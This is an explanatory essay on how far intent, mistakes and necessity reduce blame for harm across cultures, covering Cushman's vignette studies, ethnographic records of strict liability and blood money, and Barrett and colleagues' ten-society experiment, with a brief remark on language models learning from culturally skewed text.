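# How far intent reduces blame for harm in different cultures, and what this means for AI agents

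## How intent, outcome and excuses enter a judgment of blame

People usually judge blame for harm by both what happened and what the person who caused it meant to happen. Young and Saxe (2011) give the example of a hunter who fires at a bird and hits his hunting partner. People generally forgive him and the legal penalties are minimal, whereas ordinary people and courts both think a hunter who aims at his partner deserves punishment. Psychologists widely assumed that this leniency towards unintended harm was universal, but they had tested it mostly in the United States and Europe. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) reports that people in some other societies excuse unintended harm much less. The reason is disputed, and it matters for AI agents because language models learn to talk about blame from text that comes far more from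 some societies than from others.

Suppose a woman puts her bag down at a market stall and a man walks off with it. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) used a story of this kind in their fieldwork for *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*. The woman loses her bag in all three of the following versions, but the man's reason for taking it differs. In the first, he knows the bag is hers and wants what is in it, which is theft. In the second, he owns a similar bag and believes hers is his own. This is a mistake of fact, a deliberate act that rests on a false belief. In the third, he knows the bag is hers but takes it because he has seen an adrenaline injector in it and a child nearby has collapsed after a wasp sting. This is necessity, a deliberate harmful act whose purpose is to prevent a greater harm.

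An accident, in the narrow sense, is a harm that the agent did not mean to cause, as when a man trips over a bag and kicks it into a canal. Barrett and colleagues also counted taking the wrong bag by mistake as "accidental", alongside tripping and striking someone. Grouping these cases is harmless for some purposes, but an observer may well treat them differently. The man who took the wrong bag did mean to pick up that bag, and anyone inclined to blame him can say he should have looked.

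Necessity is a different kind of defence. The philosopher Austin (1956) distinguished justifications, where we accept responsibility for an act but deny that it was bad, from excuses, where we admit that it was bad but do not accept full responsibility. The man with the injector offers a justification, while the man with the wrong bag offers an excuse.

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, makes a mistake of fact a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. But a man who steals a bag that he thinks is full of vegetables, and finds jewellery in it, is still guilty of the lesser theft he believed he was committing. Carolina Academic Press' *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) sets out the Code's "choice of evils" test for necessity. The person must believe the act necessary to avoid a harm, that harm must be greater than the one that the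 broken law is meant to prevent, and the legislature must not have plainly ruled the defence out. The judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which evil was the lesser.

Strict liability makes a person answerable for a harm whatever their state of mind. Western legal systems have many such rules. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) lists breach of contract, selling alcohol to a minor in the United States, and, in many jurisdictions, a dog's first bite.

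Leaving necessity aside, the possible cases form a square.

| | Harm occurs | No harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm meant** | Deliberate harm: he takes her bag, knowing it is hers | Failed attempt: he takes what he thinks is her bag, and it turns out to be his own |
| **Harm not meant** | Accident or mistake of fact: he kicks her bag into the canal, or takes it for his own | Ordinary conduct: he picks up his own bag |

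A failed attempt is the opposite of a mistake, because the person means to cause harm but causes none. Someone who acts out of necessity causes harm on purpose, as a thief does, so both fall in the same cell and differ only in their reasons. Mitigation is how much less blame a person receives for causing harm by accident, by mistake or out of necessity than for causing the same harm deliberately and without excuse.

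### Wrongness, blame and punishment

The apparent size of the mitigation depends partly on the question an experimenter asks. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two men, Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk on a snowy day and lose control of their cars. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. They seem to have behaved equally badly, yet it seems wrong either to let Peter off with a fine or to imprison Hal for as long as Peter.

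To test whether people split their judgments in this way, Cushman wrote vignettes (short invented stories for participants to judge) in eight settings, with eight versions of each. In one setting, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will travel down the metal, and whether her partner is burned or lets go in time. Volunteers on a Harvard website read one version from each setting. Different volunteers rated how wrong the behaviour was, how permissible it was, how much blame the person deserved, or how much punishment should follow.

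What the person believed accounted for 62% of the variability in average wrongness ratings, what the person wanted for 21%, and what actually happened for only 3%. For blame, the figures were 50%, 13% and 22%. The figures for permissibility were almost identical to those for wrongness, with 3% for the outcome, and those for punishment were close to those for blame, with 20% for the outcome. These percentages exaggerate the contrast a little because they grow with the square of an effect. Taking square roots as a rough correction, belief and desire together moved blame ratings slightly more than twice as far as the outcome did, and wrongness ratings about seven times as far.

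The outcome counted for nearly as much when people were asked about punishment as when they were asked about blame. Cushman argues that the result therefore doesn't depend on the English word "blame", which can mean mere causation, as when we blame the rain for a cancelled picnic, because "punish" has no such second meaning. The split between judging wrongdoing and assigning punishment also appears in childhood. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study examines development of perception of morality* (2013) describes later work in which Cushman told children about one character who leaves with an apple that has rolled into his basket, and another who tries to steal an apple but loses it on the way. Even the older children gave intent more weight in deciding who was naughty than in deciding who deserved punishment.

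This can distort comparisons between societies. If researchers asked "how wrong?" in one country and "how much punishment?" in another, they would find a difference in the importance of intent even between identical populations. A translation of "wrong" that leans towards "punishable" could create the same false difference and be harder to notice. Barrett and colleagues found that ratings of badness, punishment and reputation tracked one another closely, but they asked each person all three questions about the same story, while Cushman asked separate groups about wrongness and blame. Some of the agreement between Barrett's ratings may come from people wanting to be consistent with the answer they had just given.

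### Two reasons for a harsh verdict

Even with the question fixed, a harsh judgment of an accident can have two quite different causes. A toy formula, with made-up numbers, makes the difference easier to see:

blame = a·H + b·p

Here H is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it did not. Judged intent, p, is how likely the observer thinks it is that the agent meant the harm, from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). The outcome weight, a, is the blame the observer adds for the harm itself. The intent weight, b, is the blame the observer adds when certain that the agent meant the harm.

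An observer with a = 1 and b = 4 who fully believes that the man mistook the bag scores the mistake at 1 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 1 and an outright theft at 1 + 4 = 5. Mitigation is therefore (5 − 1) / 5, or 80%. If the weights are swapped, so that a = 4 and b = 1, the mistake scores 4 and the theft still scores 5, so mitigation falls to 20%.

Another observer might use the earlier weights of 1 and 4 but suspect that the man is lying. If this observer thinks it 75% likely that he knew whose bag it was, the score is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, the same as the outcome-minded observer's score.

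| Observer | Mistake | Theft | Mitigation | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-minded, believes him (a = 1, b = 4, p = 0) | 1 | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Outcome-minded, believes him (a = 4, b = 1, p = 0) | 4 | 5 | 20% | 1 |
| Intent-minded, doubts him (a = 1, b = 4, p = 0.75) | 4 | 5 | 20% | 4 |

(The value of p in each row is for the mistake. For the theft and the failed attempt, all three observers are sure of the intent.)

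A researcher who collected only the first two columns of scores could not tell the outcome-minded observer from the doubter. In an actual dispute, though, the doubter's score would drop from 4 to 1 if the man produced his own, identical bag. The outcome-minded observer's score would stay at 4 whatever further proof of innocence he offered, because that observer already believed him.

A failed attempt distinguishes the doubter from the outcome-minded observer. Because no harm occurs, the score is just b, so the doubter gives 4 and the outcome-minded observer gives 1. This test works only if the story makes the malice clear. The wording of the question also matters more here than anywhere else, because Cushman's wrongness and blame ratings differed most for intended harm that did not occur.

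The other way to reveal doubt is to ask people what they think the man intended. Barrett and colleagues asked whether the agent acted "on purpose, or by accident", a wording the anthropologist Dan Sperber quotes in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*. The doubter should lean towards "on purpose", unlike the outcome-minded observer. But the wording is awkward for a mistake of fact, because a participant can believe the man completely and still answer that he took the bag on purpose. He meant to take it but didn't know it was hers. Sperber also complained more broadly that people in different places may not have understood the stories in the same way. Clark Barrett, replying under the post, allowed that "some, much, or all of the variance" might lie in interpretation. In the terms of the formula, that leaves open how much of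 the variance is b and how much is p.

Doubt about intent can also come from a cultural norm rather than suspicion. Some societies have a norm of opacity of mind, which holds that people cannot know others' thoughts or should not discuss them. Someone who took this norm literally might set p at 0.5 whatever the story stated. With a = 1 and b = 4, the mistake and the theft would then both score 3, so mitigation would be zero even though the weight on intent is unchanged.

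A strict-liability rule sets b to zero, even when the judge applying it is certain that the harm was an accident. But the two causes are linked in the history of such rules. Kupfer and colleagues list the difficulty of proving what was in someone's mind among lawmakers' reasons for strict liability. When p is hard to establish, a legislature may decide that courts need not consider it.

### Where the addition breaks down

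Cushman's first two experiments suggest that adding the effects of harm and intent is a reasonable first approximation of how the population studied assigns blame. Participants blamed failed attempts readily and accidents slightly, and harm and intent contributed almost independently. These results conflict with attribution theory, an older school of psychology, which held that blame needs both harm and intent and so implied that failed attempts are blameless.

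The formula fails when a harm occurs that the agent did not cause. In Cushman's fourth experiment, a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly sure that the rival has a deadly allergy to them. In one version nothing happens. In the other, the salad happens to contain hazelnuts, to which the rival really is allergic, and he dies. The runner acts with the same malice in both versions, and the poppy seeds have no effect. But 34.5% of readers gave him no prison time when the rival died, compared with 19.5% when the rival lived. In a second sample, the figures were 45% and 16%. No choice of a and b produces this result. Cushman calls it blame blocking. On his account, readers look for whoever caused the death, and because that isn't the runner, some don't consider what he tried to do. The result comes from a single pair of stories, and readers who did punish the runner punished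 him about equally in both versions, but a related pattern had appeared across all eight settings of the third experiment.

A more serious difficulty for comparisons between societies is that H and p are not independent. Kupfer and colleagues review evidence that bad outcomes change how observers judge the agent's state of mind. In work they describe by Kneer and Machery, people inferred more carelessness when the harm was severe, and they set stiffer penalties for severe harm even when the researchers held perceived carelessness constant. So if losing a bag does much more harm in one village than in another, people in the first may think worse of the man's state of mind even though both villages have the same weights.

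The formula has no term for carelessness. The *Model Penal Code* grades guilt in four steps: acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly (consciously disregarding a serious risk) and negligently (failing to notice a risk one should have noticed). A single p does not distinguish them. An observer who thinks the man should have checked the bag is judging his mind as well as the loss, but the formula would count the extra blame as outcome weight. *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality* (Cushman, 2015) makes the general point that "intentional" combines beliefs, desires, actions and consequences, which can occur separately. Someone who serves a guest a cake he believes is poisoned does wrong even if he wishes the guest no harm, while someone who only hopes the cake is poisoned, without believing at all that it is, does not.

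The formula also cannot account for necessity. The man who took the injector intentionally caused a loss, so he scores 5, the same as the thief. A better formula would have to subtract something for the harm he prevented, and observers may disagree about how much to subtract even if they agree about everything else.

Finally, a and b may vary even for one person. Kupfer and colleagues distinguish how hard an observer looks for evidence of someone's state of mind from how much weight the observer gives that evidence, and argue that both change with the situation. They cite an American study in which strong political partisans learned that a wrongdoer had acted by accident or for a good reason. Learning this reduced their blame less when the wrongdoer belonged to the other party.

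## Ethnographic and legal records of liability for accidents

Anthropologists were describing societies that avenge accidental killings as if they were murders long before psychologists ran experiments on blame. These descriptions were scattered through books about individual peoples, and nobody had counted them broadly until Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020) searched the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of ethnographies, for their paper *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*. They used the 146 societies in the archive that belong to the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, which anthropologists designed to be as varied as possible. Neighbouring peoples borrow customs from each other, so counting each of them as a separate case would exaggerate how common a shared custom is.

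The team retrieved all 4,706 paragraphs that the archive indexes under "liability" or that matched the keywords "accident", "murder" or "responsibility". Two coders each read half of them, saved the relevant excerpts and rated each society for strict liability. They then swapped excerpts, rated them without seeing each other's ratings, and finally settled their disagreements. They also rated collective guilt, in which a wrongdoer's whole kin group answers for the harm.

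| | Present | Intermediate | Absent | Too little information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 16 | 10 | 12 | 108 |
| Collective guilt | 45 | 6 | 20 | 75 |

Strict liability was clearly present in 42% of the 38 societies that the coders could rate. It was found in 7 of 11 societies of settled or hierarchical hunter-gatherers, 4 of 5 herding societies, 3 of 10 societies of intensive farmers and 1 of 6 horticultural societies. These groups are too small to compare, but the practice isn't confined to one region or way of life.

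Coders rated a society "intermediate" if ethnographers' reports conflicted, or if people punished accidental killers less than murderers but still heavily, for example by sparing the killer's life but demanding a large payment to the dead person's family (a blood price). So there is at least some evidence that intent made a difference in 22 of the 38 societies. The categories were also hard to tell apart. The coders' first ratings matched for only 64% of societies, although they matched for 95% of those where both coders felt confident, and most disagreements involved an "intermediate" rating.

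The 108 societies without a rating are a bigger problem. The share with strict liability in the full sample would be 11% if none of them had it and 85% if all of them did. The 42% figure describes the whole sample only if the societies with usable records resemble those without, and they probably don't. Usable records seemed to be scarcer for societies with looser kin ties, which, on Curtin and colleagues' theory, attend more to intent. British and American ethnographers were also more likely to write down a custom that seemed strange than one that matched the law at home. Both biases would make strict liability look more common than it was. Curtin and colleagues suspect an error in the other direction, because ethnographers who weren't looking for strict liability norms could easily miss them. The data don't show which error is larger.

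Most of the rated cases also concern deaths. The search terms made this more likely, since they included "murder" but not "theft". A society might execute a man for accidentally shooting someone dead but accept an apology for accidentally breaking a pot. Barrett and Saxe object that Curtin and colleagues label whole societies on this narrow basis, and say there is no evidence that any of these societies applied strict liability generally, beyond homicide.

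### Vengeance and blood money

The Nivkh, hunter-gatherers of eastern Siberia whom older books call the Gilyak, are the most extreme case in the collection. According to the ethnographer Shternberg, a killing obliged the victim's closest clansman to kill the killer, or at least some male member of the killer's clan, and avengers did not spare newborn children. The duty held even if the death was a complete accident and the supposed killer was only indirectly connected with it.

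A newborn has no relevant intentions, so the avengers cannot have been punishing a guilty mind. But this part of the custom is collective guilt, which a society can have without strict liability. A clan may be jointly responsible for its members' murders and still owe nothing, or much less, for their accidents. Among societies with information on both norms, only 48% of those with collective guilt also had strict liability. Some had strict liability without collective guilt. For example, the coders rated the Innu of Canada as having strict liability, but the Innu took revenge on the killer and not on his relatives.

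Among the Yi of south-western China, a man called Li-ch'ü Ta-i accidentally killed the son of a fellow clansman, Li-ch'ü Pieh-t'u, and the clansmen decided that Ta-i must die in return. He reluctantly accepted this and twice attempted suicide. Then Pieh-t'u died suddenly, and nobody else pressed for Ta-i's death. The demand for his life looks more like a debt owed to Pieh-t'u than a judgment of Ta-i's character, although the clansmen might have let a murderer off in the same circumstances.

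Among the Suku of what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, a killer's side owed a fixed payment of two slaves for any homicide, premeditated or accidental. The ethnographer Kopytoff explained that the system left no room to argue about the amount or about premeditation. An elder could have been sure that a death was an accident and still have demanded two slaves.

Other excerpts are weaker evidence of strict liability than their rating suggests. The Innu excerpt is about accidental deaths "as the result of a quarrel", which are less clearly accidental than a death from an arrow glancing off a tree. An American court might well treat them as manslaughter. The coders also rated the Northern Paiute of the western United States as having strict liability, because relatives demanded blood money for accidental killings. But according to the same excerpt, relatives were more likely to accept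 blood money after an accident than after a murder. This is a form of mitigation, so "intermediate" would have fitted the coders' own definition better.

Curtin and colleagues acknowledge that people in societies with strict liability sometimes consider intent, and that writers on the subject have occasionally neglected this. They cite the anthropologist Laurence Goldman's work on the Huli of Papua New Guinea. Although the subtitle of his book *The culture of coincidence* (1993) includes the phrase "absolute liability", Goldman found striking similarities between Huli and Western legal ideas about accidents.

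A more specific dispute concerns the Igbo of Nigeria, whom the coders rated "intermediate". Barrett and Saxe cite Elechi's account of Igbo justice, in which he states plainly that the Igbo distinguish murder from manslaughter. Elechi writes that penalties are negotiated, taking into account the circumstances of the death and the history between the people involved. But the excerpt behind the rating already includes a distinction, since an accidental killer might be able to come home after twenty-eight days if he offered a sacrifice to Ala, the earth deity. "Intermediate" seems a fair label, and Elechi's account doesn't overturn it.

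According to the same excerpt, some Igbo communities punished accidental and deliberate killers alike because they believed that anyone who killed by accident must have done something abominable to Ala beforehand. They took the accident as evidence of an earlier offence. This differs from both explanations for harsh judgment in the previous section, since these communities didn't think intent unimportant or doubt that the killing was an accident. Anyone who recorded only the penalty would have wrongly concluded that they were indifferent to guilt.

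Barrett and Saxe's objection to the rating of the Gikuyu of Kenya is less convincing. The coders relied on Kenyatta's statement that the *kiama*, the elders' council, treated murder and manslaughter in the same way because its main concern was that one man had taken another's life. Barrett and Saxe reply that the Gikuyu prize honesty, generosity, justice, courage and temperance, which are all inner qualities. But people can admire honesty and still impose the same penalty for every death. The reply is stronger against the broader inference that a people with a flat penalty for homicide must generally ignore what is in others' minds.

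### Opacity of mind in the Pacific

A council might also ignore intent because its members think nobody can establish it. Anthropologists have described norms of opacity of mind in many Pacific societies, and Robbins and Rumsey reviewed their reports in 2008. According to a summary by Curtin and colleagues, people who gossip about others' intentions may even be punished. A common idea is that unspoken intentions affect the world little compared with words and deeds.

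Children learn the norm early. Among the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea, the anthropologist Schieffelin found that adults did not put infants' supposed thoughts into words. When an older child mentioned a feeling, such as sadness, adults replaced it with something everyone could see, such as crying. The need for correction suggests that the children were inferring feelings anyway. Adults keep this ability. In a 2015 book on the norm in Samoa, Duranti describes several situations in which Samoans take intentions into account.

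So the norm governs what people say, and perhaps how often they think about others' thoughts, and people can have various motives for following it. *Think Twice*, a study of the Korowai language of West Papua, interprets statements about the opacity of other minds as expressing both fear of other people's dangerous unpredictability and respect for their freedom to act as they choose. On that reading, a Korowai speaker could privately feel certain that a neighbour had intended some harm and still think it wrong to say so.

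Rumsey's later fieldwork among the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea suggests another motive for the norm, one that bears directly on blame. *Intersubjectivity, deception and the 'opacity of other minds'* (Rumsey, 2013) draws on transcripts of conversations between parents and young children and of formal legal disputes. At first sight, the speakers seem indifferent to mental states. According to Barrett and Saxe, Ku Waru parents and children mentioned specific beliefs and desires much less often than North American ones did. In disputes, people almost never attributed a particular thought to anyone else, and argued that only God could know why a person had committed an offence.

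But Ku Waru parents and children were much more likely than North American ones to talk about lying and deceit. Parents who warn a child about liars must assume that people don't always say what they think. Rumsey concluded that Ku Waru speakers pay as much attention to intentions in everyday life as anyone else, and that disputants appeal to the opacity of other minds to remind each other not to believe everything people say about their own motives. Barrett and Saxe suggest that societies with an opacity norm may be especially vigilant about other minds.

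This would make Ku Waru disputants like the doubter in the previous section, ready to excuse a real mistake but unwilling to take a man's word for it. The transcripts can't prove this, because they don't show how the same disputants would judge a man whose innocence was beyond doubt. But they do show that refusing to discuss intentions doesn't always mean not caring about them. Researchers have run experiments in Fiji, where many indigenous villagers hold a similar norm, to try to measure directly how it affects moral judgment.

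### Incest, buckets and chickens in Madagascar

In Madagascar, the same adults disregard intent when judging one offence but consider it closely when judging another. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) draws on long-term fieldwork with the Vezo of the west coast and the Merina and Zafimaniry of the central highlands.

People in these communities believe that incest makes crops fail, canoes overturn and children die. A couple who share an ancestor three or four generations back may not know they are related, but their ignorance does not prevent the harm. People often discover the breach only from the misfortune that follows, and judge how serious it was by how much harm it did. The harm falls on relatives and neighbours who did nothing wrong, and many innocent people must then carry out expensive and dangerous rituals to put things right.

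From this evidence alone, a coder would probably record a rule under which intent doesn't matter. But the researchers also told a couple of people a story about a brother and sister who grow up apart, later meet without knowing they are related, and sleep together. The listeners said the siblings were not at fault, because they did not know, but that terrible misfortune would still strike their children and families.

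Astuti and Bloch think that incest provokes this reaction because it threatens kinship. Malagasy villagers experience roles such as father, elder or daughter-in-law as permanent, outlasting the people who fill them. If incest were allowed, perhaps no rule would be binding. When the researchers asked why incest leads to calamity, the villagers offered many answers, but neither they nor the researchers found any of them satisfying. Astuti and Bloch argue that people set aside the question of fault because the threat is so large and repairing the damage is so urgent.

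Fault matters again for everyday harms. A few people interviewed about a neighbour's broken bucket said that someone who stumbled over it would apologise, explain that she hadn't seen it, and offer to replace it. If she had kicked it over on purpose, there would be a fight, and the owner would take her to the village assembly, which might make her pay money as well as replace the bucket. People reasoned similarly about a neighbour's chicken. Someone who killed it by accident would apologise and give the owner one of her own, and nobody would go to the assembly.

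Breaches of ancestral taboos, such as a family's ban on eating pork, fall between these cases. If someone breaks certain taboos while hunting sea turtles, the penalty falls on the canoe, which will never catch a turtle again, whoever owns it. Yet young children suffer nothing for breaking a taboo, because they are too young to understand taboos. Astuti also told 15 adults about a baby abandoned in the forest and raised by strangers who know nothing of his origins. Four in five said his birth parents' food taboos would not affect him when he grew up, since he would not know about them. The others thought the forbidden food could still make him ill or mad.

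Much of this evidence comes from informal conversations, and Astuti and Bloch say that knowledge gained this way cannot be put into numbers. It is still strong evidence against the claim that Malagasy adults don't use intent in moral judgment, because they treat the two broken buckets so differently.

### Payment without blame

A woman who breaks someone's bucket owes a new one whether she stumbled over it or kicked it on purpose, so liability for repair is strict. Whether there is also a fight, a hearing and an extra payment depends on her intent. An ethnographer could therefore conclude that intent is irrelevant or that it matters a great deal, depending on whether they asked if she has to replace the bucket or if anyone is angry with her.

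Communities can have good reasons to require payment for a harm without asking whether it was intended. The anthropologist Sally Moore wrote a chapter on strict liability for Gluckman's *The allocation of responsibility* (1972). Curtin and colleagues report her argument that people who depend on each other and cannot easily break off relations may use strict liability to soothe resentment and repair the damaged relationship. Asking about intent could make the quarrel worse, because each side would believe its own relative and a small community may have no neutral person to decide between them. An automatic payment lets the killer's family make amends without admitting that he meant to kill.

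The village courts of the Enga, another highland people of Papua New Guinea, handle marital and property disputes and aim to restore peace within the community. According to Barrett and Saxe, they ignore intent when judging accidents and first offences. The offender's family and community usually help to pay, but not for repeat offenders. The village courts pass repeated and serious offences to the state's courts, where lawyers and witnesses formally argue about intent. Intent therefore affects who contributes to the payment and which court hears the case, but not how much a first offender owes.

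Such arrangements can fail. In *The State v Billy Kauwa* (1994), a case in Papua New Guinea's National Court of Justice, Kauwa had hit a man on the head with a piece of timber during a drunken fight. The man died a few days later, and fighting broke out between the two men's relatives. The victim's relatives rejected compensation, and Kauwa's father and brother were killed in payback, though neither had struck the blow. The state prosecuted only Kauwa, for manslaughter, and the case summary lists the payback killings under mitigating factors.

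American civil law separates payment from blame too. Compensatory damages transfer money from the person responsible for a harm to the victim, without implying malice or, in some cases, even carelessness. Punitive damages are added to express outrage, so juries may award them only for something like "reckless indifference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* explains the idea behind strict liability by comparing it to people's duty to clean up their own messes, which doesn't seem to depend on how hard they tried not to make them. The Malagasy villagers said something very similar about the bucket.

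Ordinary Americans share some of these intuitions, according to studies that Barrett and Saxe review. Adults without legal training think accident victims should receive compensation whether or not anyone meant the harm. In one set of stories, a truck hits a cyclist. College students assigned more liability if the driver was on a business trip. When the driver had hit a nail in the road that nobody could have foreseen, readers still assigned more liability if the truck was carrying dangerous chemicals. The sociologist Donald Black sees the business cases as a new form of an old pattern, with companies paying for their members' accidents as families once did. If he is right, collective liability is not limited to societies built on kinship.

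Americans also discount intent for certain crimes. Giffin and Lombrozo (2016) compared laws that draw an arbitrary line, such as speed limits, the age of consent and the legal distance from a school, with laws against reckless driving, sexual battery and drug distribution. Participants without legal training tended to disregard intent when someone had crossed an arbitrary line, but not for the other offences. An anthropologist who studied only speeding fines in the United States might well rate strict liability there as "present".

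Legal rules can also change for reasons that have little to do with how people judge each other. Gifford (2018) argues in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* that American courts replaced an earlier standard of strict liability with negligence because locomotives and other industrial machines caused far more severe injuries than people and animals had. Under negligence, people are liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. On this account, the change is weak evidence that nineteenth-century Americans had begun to care more about what was in a wrongdoer's mind.

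Still, rules and private judgments may influence each other. Curtin and colleagues think it plausible that people who live under strict liability come to think less about intentions when they judge others. Ethnographic and legal records are badly suited to testing this because they usually show what a clan, council or court demanded, and only occasionally what anyone thought of the person held liable, as in the case of the Malagasy brother and sister.

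## The ten-society experiment on intentions and mitigating circumstances

A council's demands after an accident don't necessarily show what individuals think of it. Barrett and colleagues asked 322 people in ten societies on six continents to judge the same stories. Eight of the societies were small-scale and non-Western: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia, the Tsimane of Bolivia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Martu of Western Australia, the Karo Batak of Sumatra, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea and the villagers of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. This was the first experiment of its kind in small-scale non-Western societies.

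In the first set of stories, a man committed one of four offences: hitting someone, stealing a bag, poisoning a village's water or eating a food the community disapproves of. Each participant heard four stories. In one, the man acted deliberately, and in another, he acted by accident or by mistake. The other two left out his intent but gave him a motive. In one of these, he had a reason to commit the offence, such as a history of bad relations with the person he hit or having seen expensive things in the bag. In the other, he had a reason not to, such as wanting to impress that person or having seen that the bag held nothing of value.

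Participants rated on five-point scales how good or bad the act was, whether the man should be rewarded or punished, and what other people would think of him. They also said whether he had acted on purpose, how the victim had fared and how the victim would feel about it.

Barrett and colleagues pooled stated intent and motive because the two had statistically comparable effects on the moral ratings. "High intent" covers the deliberate and the motivated acts, and "low intent" covers the rest. Pooling gives the analysis more data, but it mixes the two causes of harsh judgment, which are how much intent listeners infer and how much weight they give it. Listeners are told what the man intended when they hear that he mistook the bag for his own, but they must guess when they hear only that the bag held nothing of value. In the earlier formula, the gap between high-intent and low-intent ratings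 is the intent weight multiplied by the change in judged intent. Two societies with the same intent weight will therefore show different gaps if people in one of them are slower to infer intent from motive, perhaps because of a norm against guessing at other people's thoughts. The set also didn't include a failed attempt, which would have helped to separate the two causes.

High intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about 5. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and Barrett and colleagues' model applies the same multiplier at every step of the scale. Suppose half of the listeners call the low-intent act bad or very bad, which is odds of 1 to 1. High intent raises the odds to 5 to 1, so five listeners in six call the act bad or very bad. Barrett and colleagues write that intentional acts were "five times more likely" to earn a harsher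 rating, which makes the effect sound bigger than it is. The estimate is also imprecise. Given its standard error, the true multiplier could be anywhere from about 2 to 12.

| Offence | Multiplier | Share condemning the high-intent act, if half condemn the low-intent act |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 20 | 95% |
| Poisoning | 7 | 88% |
| All four offences together | 5 | 83% |
| Food taboo | 1.5 | 60% |

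Participants thought poisoning was the most harmful to its victims and condemned it most, but intent still made a large difference to how they judged it. This suggests that people can still consider what someone meant to do when the outcome is terrible. For the food taboo, the effect of intent was small and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect in Yasawa or among the Himba, and it made little or no difference even to judgments of poisoning and theft among the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans. The comparisons for poisoning and theft could easily have missed a moderate effect. There were 322 participants across ten societies, so each question received an average of about 16 answers for a given society, offence and level of intent.

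The effect of intent varied between societies far more for theft than for the other offences. Barrett and colleagues measured this variation separately for each offence and got 1.54 for theft, 0.50 for poisoning, 0.45 for hitting someone and 0.00 for the food taboo.

### How far apart the societies are

Across all four offences, the variance between societies in the effect of intent was 0.26 on the log-odds scale, which means a standard deviation of 0.51. The average effect on the same scale is 1.62, which corresponds to the multiplier of 5. If the variance describes how the effect itself differs from one society to the next (a random slope), about 95% of societies should have effects between 0.62 and 2.62, or multipliers between about 2 and 14.

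But the 0.26 may instead be the variance of each of two separate adjustments the model makes for a society, one to its high-intent ratings and one to its low-intent ratings. The effect of intent in that society would then depend on the difference between the two adjustments, so its variance would be twice as large, at 0.52, and its standard deviation would be 0.72. The 95% range of multipliers would run from about 1.2 to 21.

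The main text of the article doesn't specify which model Barrett and colleagues used. Their table gives a single variance for how ratings of the four offences differed between societies, which implies separate adjustments for that term, and it lists the intent term in the same format. It also reports no correlation between slopes and intercepts, which researchers often estimate when they fit random slopes. These details suggest the wider range but don't prove it. The results from Yasawa and the Himba also fit the wider range slightly better, because a society in which intent had no effect would be 3.2 standard deviations below the average under the narrower range but only 2.2 under the wider one. Both ranges are rough, since ten societies are too few to estimate a variance precisely.

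Even the narrower range allows large differences between societies. If half the people in each society condemned the low-intent act, 65% would condemn the high-intent act in a society at the bottom of that range, compared with 93% in one at the top.

### Excuses for hitting someone

The stories in the second set all involved a blow, but the reason for it varied. They included a deliberate blow with no defence, for comparison, and blows with five possible defences. Each participant judged three of the stories.

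In the self-defence story, the man hits someone who is attacking him. In the necessity story, he hits someone who stands between him and a bucket he needs to put out a fire. Both defences reduced condemnation in every society, often to neutral or nearly so. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa thought the man who defended himself deserved praise, and those in Storozhnitsa also praised the man who went for the bucket. Yasawans accepted both defences, although intent had made no significant difference to their ratings of the first set of stories. Across the societies, a blow struck for any of the other reasons had 25 times the odds of a harsher rating.

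The societies differed in how far they excused a mistake of fact. In this story, a man hits someone when he steps into what he believes is a fight, but the two people were only playing. His mistake reduced condemnation a great deal in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but not at all in Yasawa. The societies divided in the same way over insanity, in a story about a man with a history of mental illness. Barrett and Saxe later wrote that people in places like Los Angeles treat justified mistakes as "basically completely exonerating", for hitting someone as well as for theft and poisoning. However, the 2016 article describes judgments of the mistaken rescuer as still negative across societies.

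The last man believes that hitting a weak person is praiseworthy because it toughens him up, although the people around him disagree. No society treated his belief as an excuse. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a weak form of moral objectivism may be close to universal, meaning that people nearly everywhere think an act can be wrong even if the person doing it sincerely believes it is right. A simpler explanation is that the man meant to hit someone, knew he was doing so and had no facts wrong, so even an observer who cares a great deal about intent has no reason to go easy on him.

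In Austin's terms, the societies agreed about justifications and disagreed about excuses. It may matter more that the defences differ in what a bystander can see. A bystander can see an attacker or a fire, but can't see that the man misread a playful scuffle or that his mind was disordered. Someone who distrusts claims about other people's thoughts could therefore accept self-defence and necessity but reject mistake and mental disorder. So could someone who cares only about outcomes, since a burning building is worse than a bruise. The universal acceptance of self-defence and necessity is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that people everywhere consider mental states. A story in which the man hits an attacker without noticing the attack would be a better test, but the set didn't include one.

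### The strong and weak moral intent hypotheses

Barrett and colleagues tested what they call the moral intent hypothesis and, in light of the results, divided it into a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, humans by nature consider a person's reasons for acting in most kinds of moral judgment, especially judgments of harm, so reasons should matter about equally in every society. In the weak version, reasons matter to some extent in every society, but how much depends on the society and the context.

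They reject the strong version, mainly because intent made so little difference in some societies to judgements of poisoning and theft, the two offences that participants considered most harmful. They accept the weak version because every society treated self-defence and necessity as mitigating, and every society except Yasawa showed an effect of intent for at least one offence in the first set.

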